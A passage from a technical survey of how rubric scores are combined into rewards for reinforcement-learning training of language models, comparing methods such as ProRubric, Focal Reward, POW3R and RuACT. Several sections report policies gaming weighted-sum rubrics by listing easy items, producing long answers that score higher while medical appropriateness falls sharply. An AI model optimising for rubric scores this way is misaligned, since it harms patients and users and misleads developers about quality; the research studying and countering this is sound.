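Applying a curve to the final total conflicts with many reinforcement-learning methods. These methods estimate the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the expected value of what follows, but with a curve, the value of the next gain also depends on how much the agent has already collected. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes the same incompatibility for many non-linear measures of risk. In the food and drink world, Smith and colleagues dealt with it by including past rewards in what the agent observes.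 The problem matters less for language models, because GRPO avoids it when the trainer scores each finished response as a whole. It still affects language-model agents that earn rewards over many steps if the trainer estimates the value of each step separately.

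## Language-model training in which the aggregation function changes

The most direct evidence on aggregation functions comes from training runs that share a starting model and data but combine the scores differently. Few such runs exist for language models. One detailed set comes from drug design, where software computes graded scores, and another from medical advice, where a judge gives pass/fail verdicts.

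### Molecules that must meet every requirement

Gao and colleagues trained language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to edit molecules that are good enough in some respects and deficient in others, as often happens in drug development. Each task covers three to five properties, such as liver toxicity or the ability to enter the brain. The model has to improve each property that falls short of its threshold by a set margin, and keep each property that already meets its threshold within that margin of its starting value.

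The properties are measured in different units, so the reward uses the sigmoid scores described earlier. A score equals 0.5 when a deficient property has improved by exactly the required margin. In GRPO training, the reward is the geometric mean of these scores.

Suppose one molecule improves two properties by twice the required margin and leaves a third unchanged, while another improves all three by exactly the required margin. Their scores are about (0.99, 0.99, 0.01) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Only the second molecule meets all three requirements, yet its arithmetic mean is lower, at 0.50 against 0.66. Its geometric mean is higher, at 0.50 against 0.19.

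With GDPO, the trainer takes a soft minimum of the standardised scores instead. Scores of (1.5, 1.5, −1.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) have the same sum, but the soft minimum is −1.59 for the uneven set and −0.60 for the even one.

Gao and colleagues tested the parts of this reward on Mistral-7B, using five tasks of 500 molecules each. An edit counts as a success if every deficient property improves by its margin and every other property stays within its band. Similarity, scored from 0 to 1, measures how much of the original structure the edit preserves.

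| Reward | Success, GRPO (%) | Success, GDPO (%) | Similarity, GRPO | Similarity, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 33.7 | 33.7 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Arithmetic mean | 24.2 | 9.5 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| Geometric mean (GRPO) or soft minimum (GDPO) | 39.7 | 37.3 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| The same, with sigmoid scores | 48.9 | 47.0 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

With either method, training on the arithmetic mean left the model worse than it started. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the policy improving the easy properties at the expense of the rest. Their plots for a five-property task fit this explanation, since the arithmetic-mean runs failed to keep every property in its safe range.

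The table has no row for sigmoid scores combined with an arithmetic mean. That run would show how much saturation achieves without a total in which the benefit of improving one property depends on the others. The example of the two molecules suggests that it might not achieve much, because the average of the sigmoid scores is still higher for the molecule that fails one requirement.

The missing run would also help explain why the arithmetic mean failed. Penalised logP, a measure related to how readily a molecule dissolves in fat, has a required margin of 1.0, while the other margins are 0.1 or 0.2. A plain average of raw values would give it far too much influence. Differences in scale can't be the whole explanation, because GDPO removes them by standardising and its arithmetic mean did even worse. Gao and colleagues don't specify how the runs without sigmoids scored properties that should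 stay the same, or how the geometric mean handled penalised logP, which can be negative.

Adding sigmoids under GRPO raised the success rate but lowered the average relative improvement in the deficient properties from 108.4 to 96.1. This is the one hint that saturation had an effect, since one would expect smaller improvements when the reward stops rising once a property passes its target. Under GDPO, however, adding sigmoids raised the average improvement from 104.2 to 110.4.

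The success measure suits these totals because it requires every condition to hold. The evaluation generates 20 candidates for each molecule and selects a successful one if it can, so 48.9% is the share of molecules for which at least one of 20 edits works. The same software computed the properties for both the reward and the test. Gao and colleagues report no repeated runs, although random variation in the test set is unlikely to explain gaps of 15 points or more.

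On five further tasks, training with the full GRPO reward raised the average success rate from 24.4% to 39.5%. Gao and colleagues call these tasks out-of-domain, but their reinforcement-learning data contains 10,000 molecules for each of the ten tasks, so these five seem to have been new only to the starting model. Success stayed low on two of them, rising from 4.8% to 7.6% and from 1.4% to 3.4%.

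### Higher rubric scores and worse medical answers

Applying a non-linear function to a single pass/fail verdict has the same effect as changing its weight, so the useful alternatives to a weighted sum work on groups of verdicts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares several of these alternatives in medicine. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO for 300 steps, on prompts with about 30 criteria each. A Doubao model gave the verdicts during training, and the researchers ran each main version three times.

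The study scores the trained models on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the HealthBench score on the long list of criteria written for each question, which resembles the lists used in training. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. This set was not used in training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both. It scored 0.62 on a measure of agreement with physicians' verdicts, compared with 0.65 for the average physician.

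Training Qwen3-4B on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Qwen3-8B's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Qwen3-4B's answers grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was not to bury the emergency referral in a long answer.

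The researchers also had two models compare answers without a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model's medical answers in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna chose them in 94%, excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts.

### Measuring the incentive before training

If their weights are equal, a weighted sum rewards a reminder to drink water as much as a correct decision about urgency. The reminder is much easier to produce, so a policy can gain more reward by adding many such items than by improving its decisions.

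The researchers checked for this incentive without training a model. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how each edit changed the reward on a 100-point scale. They compared the weighted sum with a version that gives credit for a group of criteria only when all of them are met, and with their own method, ProRubric, which also rewrites each group.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria | ProRubric |
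|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, dropping an answer's key recommendation and naming one extra item raises its score by about 6 points, if the two effects add up. Grouping removes the gain from naming an extra item. But none of the three rewards penalises dropping the recommendation by much, and ProRubric's 2.2-point penalty only cancels the estimated gain it gives for naming an extra item.

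### Length, judge, penalty, weights and data

Halving the limit on response length shortened the trained model's answers by 42% but raised appropriateness only from 26.0 to 27.1. Excess length therefore seems to be more a symptom of the problem than its cause.

Changing the final judge altered the size of the loss but not its direction. GPT-5.6-luna scored everything much lower than DeepSeek-V4-Pro but ranked eleven models similarly (rank correlation 0.84). Under Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge, appropriateness fell by 8.2 points and coverage rose by 17.7, so a developer who evaluated with that judge would see a large improvement and a fairly small loss.

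A penalty for drifting from the starting model restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to prevent most learning. With a coefficient of 0.04, appropriateness was 49.3 and coverage was 28.4. With coefficients of 0.005 and 0.01, coverage also fell below 29, but appropriateness stayed between 25 and 28.

Reweighting the criteria didn't help either. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave no weight to formatting and duplicate criteria, and penalised needless tests. Appropriateness was 25.3, slightly lower than with the original weights.

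To check the data, they trained the model to imitate high-scoring responses released with the training rubrics, without reinforcement learning. Appropriateness rose well above the untrained model's score, to 66.3, and HealthBench coverage was about the same as ProRubric's. In medicine, imitation led to higher appropriateness than any reward in the study. Performance fell elsewhere, including by 5.7 points on the medical exam questions in MedQA.

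The weighted sum's low appropriateness score is also partly due to the list of criteria. Adding one fixed criterion, which asks the response to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, raised the score from 26.0 to 34.2. The researchers don't count this as part of their method, because the criterion is close to what the physicians' criteria check. But a developer who knows what a rubric is missing may gain as much by adding it as by changing how the total is calculated.

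### Why grouping changes what a criterion is worth

In the simplest version of the grouping, a language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups and leaves their wording unchanged. A group scores the combined weight of its criteria if all of them are met and zero otherwise. This raised coverage from 32.1 to 33.8 and appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9, which recovers about a third of the 28.1 points that appropriateness had lost.

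The expected reward shows how the incentive changes. Let pᵢ be the probability that a response meets criterion i. Under a weighted sum, the effective weight of pᵢ is always wᵢ. Now suppose that m criteria form a group with combined weight W. If they succeed independently, the group's expected contribution is

W·p₁·p₂·…·pₘ

and the effective weight of pᵢ is

W × the product of the other pass rates in the group

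This product is the probability that a response meets all the other criteria in the group. Independence simplifies the formula, but even without it, fixing one criterion changes the group's result only in responses that already meet all the others.

In a group of five criteria with a weight of 1 each, a policy might meet four easy ones 90% of the time and make the right decision about urgency 20% of the time. A weighted sum gives each criterion an effective weight of 1. Grouping gives the decision 5 × 0.9⁴, or 3.3, and each easy criterion 5 × 0.9³ × 0.2, or 0.7. Within a group, effective weights are inversely proportional to pass rates, as they would be for a sum of the pass rates' logarithms. Grouping can therefore direct training towards a neglected pass/fail criterion.

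The same formula has a drawback when the policy is weak. If all five pass rates are 20%, each effective weight is 0.008. With equal pass rates, grouping gives these criteria more weight than summing does only when the pass rate is above 67%. This also suggests why deleting the key recommendation lowers the reward so little in the edit test, because the deletion can't reduce the group's reward further if another criterion in the group has already failed.

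The training runs don't clearly confirm this mechanism. By the end of training, the policies were more likely to have completed groups that initially lacked one criterion than groups that lacked several. The formula predicts this, but it also happened with the weighted sum.

### ProRubric

ProRubric replaces each group of criteria with a short description of what a good answer achieves, and the judge gives one verdict per description. Each description ends with a failure clause, a condition that makes the answer fail that group whatever else it contains. For a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turns 32 criteria into four: recognising the emergency, explaining possible causes, describing the tests to expect and communicating clearly. An answer fails the first if it presents the situation as non-urgent.

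The table shows averages over three runs with Qwen3-4B. In the partial-credit version, the judge rates each group on a four-level scale instead of pass or fail.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Criteria grouped with unchanged wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the unchanged list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
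| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without most failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

All the alternatives beat the weighted sum on both measures, but strict conjunction had no special advantage over the others. Partial credit did as well as pass or fail, and so did a judge that read the unchanged list and gave a single score from 1 to 10. The researchers therefore don't claim that strict conjunction is the better rule. None of the successful versions scores each criterion alone and adds up the results.

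ProRubric's score of 36.8 is still 17 points below the untrained model's. The method adds its groups together in the ordinary way, so a policy can still raise its reward by writing more, and answers after ProRubric training averaged 9,800 characters. In a repeat of the training with regular checkpoints, the weighted sum lowered appropriateness from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps and to 23.8 by the end. With ProRubric, appropriateness was 50.3 after 50 steps and 35.3 at the end, so the decline was slower and about a third smaller.

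A mild drift penalty helped ProRubric much more than it helped the weighted sum. At a coefficient of 0.01, ProRubric reached 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, against 27.9 and 27.7 for the weighted sum. Someone who cares mainly about appropriateness might prefer this version to the main one. The researchers had predicted that ProRubric would lead by at least 5 points at a coefficient of 0.04, but it led by 4.3.

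### Results outside medicine

To compare domains, the researchers trained separate policies and scored them on the same four criteria: putting the main request first, adapting to the user, leaving out needless material, and separating supported claims from uncertain ones. The changes are averages over three runs.

| Domain | Untrained score | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
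| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In dialogue, a single overall score for the unchanged list of criteria recovered almost as much as ProRubric did, so the aggregation seems to have caused the loss there too. That loss may matter less to users, though, because it came mostly from the criterion about needless material, and both judges preferred the trained policy when they compared answers without a rubric.

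Science is different because its criteria ask for substantive steps, such as deriving a threshold energy. Naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases. Changing how the original criteria were combined recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5, so most of ProRubric's benefit in science came from grouping and rewriting together. The judges also disagreed about whether training had done harm. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the answers trained on the weighted sum in 262 of 300 pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's answers in 90% of the pairs it decided.

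Writing improved under both rewards, and the researchers don't know why. Their science rubrics average 7.5 criteria and their other rubrics 27 to 32, so they can't separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric's form. On ResearchQA, a test of scholarly answers that rewards breadth, ProRubric scored 61.1, below the weighted sum's 62.9.

### A gate on essential criteria

A gate requires a response to meet all of the most important criteria and leaves the rest in a weighted sum. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one to train a model that answers questions about images. The method, RLR³, labels each criterion essential or additional. The reward is zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more receive only partial marks, so success on additional criteria can't make up for failure on essential ones. Otherwise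 the reward is the weighted sum of all the scores.

Before applying the gate, the trainer stretches each criterion's scores within the group of responses. This is meant to separate good responses with nearly equal scores, the opposite of saturation. With a threshold of 0.5, raw scores of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 become 0.50, 0.78 and 1.00. The gate can then give zero even to a response that scores 0.95 on two essential criteria. This happens if other responses in its group range from 0.90 to 0.99 on both, because two stretched scores of 0.78 count as two partial failures.

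Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B on three datasets and compared RLR³ with ordinary training on verifiable answers. RLR³ averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher over 15 benchmarks, and its best result was 78.2, up from 73.5 before training. The comparison changes the criteria, the stretching and the gate together, and no ablation isolates the gate. The only separate tests were of the scoring model, such as hiding the reference answer from it. Measuring the gate's contribution would require a run with the same criteria in a plain weighted sum.

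### When a policy rarely meets the whole group

Strict totals give a weak policy little to learn from. GRPO gets no signal from a group whose rewards are all equal. If each response meets every criterion with probability q, a group of G responses with an all-or-nothing reward gives no signal with probability

(1 − q)ᴳ + qᴳ

A policy that meets each of ten criteria 80% of the time, independently, meets all ten in 11% of its responses. In 40% of groups of eight responses, none meets all ten, so the group gives no signal. If the policy meets each criterion 60% of the time, 95% of groups give no signal.

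The problem occurred in the single-group version of ProRubric, where 63% to 66% of groups had identical rewards. Even so, coverage was only 1.5 points lower than with several groups, and appropriateness was no worse.

The problem was much more severe in a document-retrieval task from *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), where a reward based solely on whether the right document was found differed within only 6.5% of groups. A denser reward made from retrieval measures alone preserved the training signal, but the trained model retrieved no better among the top three results than a system that didn't rewrite the query. Adding expert criteria did improve retrieval, so the variation in a reward also has to reflect something worth learning.

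All-or-nothing rewards can beat partial credit when the starting model is capable. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions, with rubrics averaging 6 to 10 criteria. The model scored 58.1 with an all-or-nothing reward, 53.6 with a reward for the share of criteria met, and 55.7 with a hybrid of the two. The test gives credit only for meeting every criterion, which favours the all-or-nothing reward. The method gained 6.7 points overall, so the model already met every criterion on about half of the test prompts before training.

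*Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for open models, also gives a positive reward only when a response meets every criterion. Its automatically checked prompts have two to six constraints each, and the rubrics of Yu and colleagues have about three criteria per question. A response is more likely to meet every criterion when the list is this short.

Other methods aim to keep the strict goal while still using failed responses for training. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) removes the unmet constraints from the instruction, so that the response becomes a correct answer to an easier request. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) trains a second model to predict which words in the response matter for each constraint, and adds a term that rewards or penalises those words. The trainer standardises this term within a single response, so the term can provide a training signal even when every response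 in the group fails.

When near misses earn partial credit, several of them can add up to more than one real success. *ScopeIF* (2026) prevents this by limiting the credit. A response that fully meets m of n constraints earns at least m/n and always less than (m + 1)/n, however close it comes on the rest. With four constraints, a response that meets two and nearly meets the other two earns less than 0.75, the minimum for a response that meets three. The reward reduces sparsity by not requiring every constraint to be met, so one fully met constraint can still make up for another.

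### Where saturation and conjunction part ways

When scores are graded, saturation and conjunction both push a policy to improve where a response is weak, so the results of Gao and colleagues support totals that favor balance but don't show which of the two matters. The log-sigmoid and dual-center clipping experiments don't show this either, because the first counted only success on both criteria and the second limited the judge's confidence rather than the credit for doing well.

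Saturation and conjunction have opposite effects on groups of pass/fail criteria. If three of four criteria are easy and the fourth is the decision that matters, a response that meets only the easy ones earns 0.75 when the reward is the share of criteria met. Taking the square root of that share raises the reward to 0.87, which leaves only 0.13 to gain from getting the decision right. Conjunction gives the same response 0, so getting the decision right would gain the full 1.

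Diminishing returns within such a group would therefore probably make the failure in medicine worse, because the policy had already learned to meet the easy criteria. Diminishing returns could help if the developer wants some progress in every group and considers the criteria within a group interchangeable. None of these studies trained a model on the square root of the share met in each group. ProRubric with partial credit comes closest, but its judge rates the whole rewritten group instead of counting criteria, so a response that misses the key decision can still get a low rating.

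## Language-model training in which weights fall as criteria are met

A developer can also create diminishing returns without applying a curve to individual scores. The total remains a weighted sum, but a criterion's weight falls as the policy gets better at meeting it. Because the weight depends on how a whole group of responses performs, this works even for pass/fail verdicts, where a curve on each score has no effect.

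*CompoWorld* (2026), on training general-purpose agents, uses one of the simplest rules. If a share p of the sampled responses meets a criterion, its weight is proportional to

λ + (1 − p)

where λ is a constant. With λ = 0.1, a criterion that 90% of responses meet gets a weight of 0.2, and one that 20% meet gets 0.9.

### Fixed curves and moving weights

With a fixed saturating function, the trainer transforms each score and adds the results, so the same scores earn the same reward throughout training. When the weights move instead, the trainer measures how well a group of responses does on each criterion, sets the weights for the whole group, and adds the weighted scores without transforming them. The same scores can therefore earn a different reward later in training.

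Suppose three responses score (1.0, 0.2), (0.2, 1.0) and (0.6, 0.6) for accuracy and clarity. Both criteria average 0.6, so the CompoWorld rule weights them equally and the three responses tie. A sum of square roots would still rank the even response, (0.6, 0.6), highest. If the second response instead scores (1.0, 0.2), accuracy averages 0.87 and clarity 0.33. The CompoWorld weights become 0.23 for accuracy and 0.77 for clarity, which gives the even response a total of 0.60 and the other two 0.39 each.

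Moving weights therefore correct a policy that neglects a criterion overall, but not lopsided responses whose faults cancel out across the group. The same difference appeared earlier between applying a curve to averages and applying it to each response. A weight of λ + 1 − p is the slope of (1 + λ)p − p²/2, so the CompoWorld rule trains the policy to increase a concave function of its pass rates. Fan and colleagues treat weighting and aggregation as separate choices that can be combined, so a developer could use a fixed curve for balance within responses and moving weights for balance across them.

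### Focal Reward

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, estimate saturation afresh for every group of eight responses. The judge compares the responses in pairs and scores them from 0 to 10 on each criterion. The trainer then takes four steps:

1. It adds the scores with the starting weights and gives each response 1 point for beating another, or 2 for beating it clearly, with matching deductions for losses.
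2. It averages the scores on each criterion, counting responses with high rewards more heavily, and divides by 10. The result is the criterion's saturation, P.
3. It multiplies each weight by (1 − P + ε)^γ and rescales the weights to keep their total the same.
4. It repeats the comparisons with the new weights, using the same scores, and trains on the resulting rewards.

The quantity 1 − P is the criterion's headroom, ε is a smoothing constant, and γ is 2 by default. Ignoring ε, the factor is 0.01 for a criterion with a saturation of 0.9 and 0.36 for one with a saturation of 0.4, so the second gains 36 times as much weight relative to its starting value. In step 2, each response counts in proportion to exp(reward/10). Rewards range from −14 to 14, so the best response can count about 16 times as much as the worst.

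Huang, Zhao and colleagues trained three models on general and scientific prompts. The table gives averages over six benchmarks: AlpacaEval 2.0, Arena-Hard, WritingBench, EQ-Bench 3, GPQA Diamond and HealthBench.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.82 | 49.98 | 54.42 |
| Veto | 40.19 | 53.70 | 61.38 |
| Minimum score | 40.59 | 53.96 | 61.30 |
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 43.49 | 58.01 | 65.47 |
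| Weighted sum, weights from GPT-4o | 43.25 | 58.64 | 66.36 |
| Focal Reward, starting from equal weights | 45.68 | 60.02 | 67.91 |
| Focal Reward, starting from GPT-4o's weights | 45.25 | 59.96 | 68.86 |

Averaged over six benchmarks, the better version of Focal Reward beat the best fixed total by 2.19, 1.38 and 2.50 points on the three models tested. The version that started from GPT-4o's criterion weights won on every benchmark with every model, 18 comparisons in all. Over half of the 30B model's 2.50-point gain came from Arena-Hard, where its score rose from 80.21 to 88.69. Its average gain on the other five benchmarks was 1.3 points.

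The veto and the minimum both did worse than a plain weighted sum, by about 3 to 5 points. This is evidence against those two totals in this setting, but the comparison doesn't include a gentler curve. A sum of square roots or logarithms would have been easy to test because the scores were graded. The results therefore can't separate the benefit of moving weights from the benefit of diminishing returns in general.

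The ablations used Qwen2.5-7B and the four general benchmarks, on which Focal Reward averaged 48.62 and the equally weighted sum averaged 46.15. Computing the new weights once and then freezing them gave 46.04, so adjusting once for initial difficulty brought no benefit. Averaging all responses equally in step 2 gave 46.70, so most of the gain depended on giving better responses more weight when measuring saturation. This is a little surprising because that weighting is so mild.

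Focal Reward also has the most direct evidence on balance. Huang, Zhao and colleagues sorted criteria by the untrained model's average score, calling those below 5 hard and those above 8.5 easy. These are the mean scores after training on general prompts:

| Model | Hard: untrained | Hard: weighted sum | Hard: Focal Reward | Easy: untrained | Easy: weighted sum | Easy: Focal Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
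| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.24 | 5.24 | 5.71 | 9.37 | 9.51 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.87 | 4.82 | 5.18 | 9.31 | 9.45 | 9.44 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2.74 | 4.27 | 4.56 | 9.32 | 9.46 | 9.45 |

Focal Reward raised scores on the hard criteria by a further 0.3 to 0.5 points while barely lowering those on the easy ones, and the scientific prompts showed the same pattern. Its responses were also 17% to 32% shorter. But the plain weighted sum had already improved the hard criteria by 1.5 to 2 points on these prompts, far more than it improved the easy ones. Part of that rise may be regression to the mean, because the criteria were chosen for their low initial scores. Even so, the hard criteria did not lag under a fixed sum here. Easy criteria have little room to improve, so the policy runs out of easy gains even when the weights stay fixed.

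### POW3R

Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) address a different concern in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, that many criteria provide no training signal. They sampled groups of responses from two untrained models on 1,300 prompts, some about images and some medical. Between 17% and 26% of the criteria were met by every response in the group, and another 20% to 33% were met by none. Together, these criteria held 45% to 51% of the "training pressure", the researchers' term for a criterion's share of the reward weight within its category. The human-assigned weights were almost unrelated to how much the verdicts varied.

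Those percentages overstate the loss. As *RuACT* (2026) points out, GRPO's standardisation cancels the effect of a criterion's weight when every response in a group receives the same verdict on it. Reducing that weight helps only if it changes the balance among the criteria whose verdicts still vary.

POW3R, the method of Tyagi and colleagues, multiplies each human weight by a factor based on the standard deviation of the verdicts, √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of verdicts that are positive. To calculate the factor, the trainer divides the standard deviation by the average for the criterion's category, averages the result with 1, and limits it to between 0.67 and 1.5. After each epoch, or pass through the training data, the factor moves a fifth of the way to its new value. Each category keeps a fixed share of the reward, and the final evaluation uses the original human weights.

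The next table compares the rules for three criteria in one category, each with a starting weight of 1. It uses λ = 0.1 for CompoWorld, omits ε for Focal Reward, and shows the values POW3R's factors would approach if the pass rates stayed the same.

| Rule | 10% met | 50% met | 90% met |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompoWorld | 1.67 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Focal Reward | 2.27 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| POW3R | 0.91 | 1.18 | 0.91 |

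POW3R lowers a criterion's weight only once more than half of the responses meet it. Below that point, the weight rises with the pass rate, just as a sigmoid's slope rises up to its midpoint. The rule favours the criteria that currently separate good responses from bad ones, which are not necessarily those the policy does worst on.

Tyagi and colleagues trained three models on image prompts and three on HealthBench, with three runs for each reward. POW3R beat the plain weighted sum by 1.6 to 3.1 points. Giving every category the same total weight, with no adaptation, also beat the plain weighted sum, by 0.8 to 1.7 points. On average, this fixed weighting accounts for nearly half of POW3R's advantage.

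With POW3R, the share of image prompts for which the response met every required criterion was about 2 points higher than with the weighted sum. This share is a useful sign of balance because doing well on other criteria can't offset a failed requirement. On HealthBench, the share of perfect responses rose by 1.6 points for one model and hardly changed for the other two. Across both datasets and six outside image benchmarks, POW3R had the best result in 24 of 30 comparisons.

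The claimed speed-up is harder to accept. With Qwen3-VL-4B on image prompts, POW3R reached a validation score of 46% in 83 steps, while the category-balanced reward took 332. But every POW3R factor starts at 1 and changes only after an epoch, and the published batch settings imply that 83 steps cover at most about 2,700 of the 8,000 training prompts. The two rewards should therefore still have been identical at step 83. Either the implementation differs from the description or something else caused the early lead.

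Tests by other groups found smaller gains. Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B once with each reward, and POW3R finished 0.9 points above ordinary GRPO. DIVA, which also weights criteria by how much their scores vary, showed no clear gain. In *RuACT*, a reweighting baseline inspired by POW3R gained 0.8 points over GRPO with Qwen3-4B. With Qwen3-1.7B, it gained only 0.2 points and lowered both medical scores.

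### SPARD

Zhi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SPARD*, set weights by recent improvement instead of current performance. For each of eight criteria, such as correctness and fluency, the trainer tracks a running average of the score, μ, and of its standard deviation, σ. The reliable gain is

Q = change in (μ − 0.1σ)

and the new weight is proportional to the old weight times exp(3Q). Subtracting part of σ makes the rule less responsive to noisy gains.

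The aim is to shift effort from criteria that have stalled to those that are still improving. But a stalled criterion may be one that the policy has mastered or one that it can't learn, and the rule treats them alike. There is also a problem in the arithmetic. If the trainer measures each gain from the previous update, the gains add up, and a criterion's weight is proportional to

starting weight × exp(3 × total reliable gain since the start)

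Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and their spread is constant. If accuracy climbs from 0.4 to 0.8 and levels off, while clarity stays at 0.3, accuracy's weight ends up at 3.3 times clarity's and stays there, which is closer to increasing returns than to diminishing ones.

SPARD nevertheless beat an equally weighted sum by about 1.5 points on average over seven benchmarks, with both Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. It also gives more weight to the types of prompt on which responses differ most in the criteria it currently favours. This prompt weighting seems to matter more than the changing criterion weights. On five benchmarks, removing the prompt weighting lowered scores by 1.4 points with Qwen2.5-7B and 1.5 with Qwen3-8B, while removing the changing criterion weights lowered them by 0.8 and 0.3. With a 32-billion-parameter model, SPARD scored lower than the equal-weight sum on instruction-following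 and programming, and higher on science, creative writing and chat. Zhi and colleagues list the linear total as a limitation and recommend work on non-linear ones.

### Splitting a criterion instead of discounting it

*RuACT* raises the standard for a saturated criterion instead of lowering its weight. During medical training of Qwen3-4B, all eight responses met the criterion in 36% of cases and none did in 25%. In a sample of saturated cases, a separate judge found differences in quality among the responses 71% of the time. For instance, a vague warning and one that tells the patient which symptoms need urgent care can both pass "explains the side effects".

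When a criterion is saturated, a language model proposes finer "child" criteria. The trainer keeps up to three that some responses pass and others fail. The original criterion keeps half its weight and the children share the rest, so the topic's total weight stays the same. Discounting the criterion would instead move weight to other topics, on the assumption that the policy has done enough on this one.

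The method teaches the model to meet criteria that none of its responses meet. Adding such a criterion to the prompt raised how often the untrained model met it from 1% to 91%, so the model could usually do what was asked but rarely did so without being told. RuACT trains the model to imitate the word probabilities it produces when the prompt includes the criterion, but only if a response written with that prompt earns more total reward than every response to the original prompt.

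| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a weighted sum | 45.04 | 56.52 |
| Reweighting inspired by POW3R | 45.27 | 57.28 |
| Splitting only | 46.98 | 57.34 |
| Teaching only | 46.29 | 57.59 |
| Full RuACT | 47.17 | 59.12 |

These are averages over two medical and two scientific benchmarks. Splitting alone clearly beat reweighting with the smaller model but only matched it with the larger one. The new criteria seem to track quality. On fresh responses, they raised agreement between the reward's ranking and an independent judge from 57.7% to 60.8%, while randomly shuffled child criteria lowered it to 53.6%. Splitting requires a lot of extra judging, since the trainer kept only 21% of the child criteria it tested.

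### When a discounted criterion gets worse

Lowering a criterion's weight as it is met risks regression on that criterion. Under Focal Reward, a criterion with a saturation of 0.95 has a hundredth of the weight of one at 0.5, if their starting weights are equal and ε is negligible. A response that scores 0 instead of 10 on the first could make up the loss by gaining 0.1 on the second. Once enough responses fail the first criterion, its saturation falls and its weight rises again, but the policy may swing back and forth in the meantime. POW3R's limits of 0.67 and 1.5 prevent such extreme ratios.

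Benchmark averages don't show whether a policy got worse on criteria it already met before training. Focal Reward reports results for these easy criteria, and the share of responses passing them was between 0.4 percentage points lower and 0.8 points higher than with the weighted sum. That share is still an average over many criteria, so a few could have deteriorated. Tyagi and colleagues plot six categories separately for one model, and POW3R scored higher than the fixed rewards in all of them, but a category can improve while one of its criteria declines. Zhi and colleagues plot all eight of their criteria and report gains in those related to creative writing and chat, with the rest about level with the equally weighted sum. *RuACT* tracks criteria that no response met at first. After training, the policy met 42.9% of them at least once in eight attempts, compared with 35.0% with GRPO. The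 comparisons of POW3R and DIVA by Yazdani and colleagues report only average scores.

Reducing a criterion's weight as it is met works poorly for rare but serious failures. If 99% of responses already avoid a dangerous drug combination, all of these rules except SPARD's would give that criterion little weight, though the remaining 1% may matter more than everything else in the rubric. A veto outside the weighted sum would still apply in full however well the policy performs.

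### What the policy is being trained to maximise

When the weights change during training, a rising reward no longer shows that the policy is improving, because the measure has changed too. Evaluating with fixed weights, as POW3R does, makes scores comparable during training, but it doesn't settle which trade-off the training favours.

In simple cases, training with changing weights still optimises a fixed objective. For example, if a criterion's factor is exactly (1 − p)², training reduces a weighted sum of the cubed shortfalls, (1 − p)³. Focal Reward departs from this because it estimates saturation from a few responses, favours the better ones, and converts totals into wins and losses. SPARD's weights depend on how far each criterion has improved since the start of training, so two policies with identical scores can be given different rewards.

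Strong reweighting can also override the developer's priorities. Focal Reward ended with very similar weights (cosine similarity about 0.9) whether it started from equal weights or GPT-4o's. Huang, Zhao and colleagues present this as robustness, but it also means that labelling one criterion as more important than another has limited influence on training. *MetaRubric* reweights groups of criteria in response to the policy's errors, but is designed to preserve the rubric's original requirements.

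### Criteria that are hard or badly judged

A rule that gives more weight to criteria that are further from being met treats neglected and impossible criteria alike. If every response fails a criterion, that criterion gets the highest weight but still provides no training signal, as the derivation in *CompoWorld* confirms. The danger is that a response will occasionally be passed by mistake, and the high weight will amplify the error.

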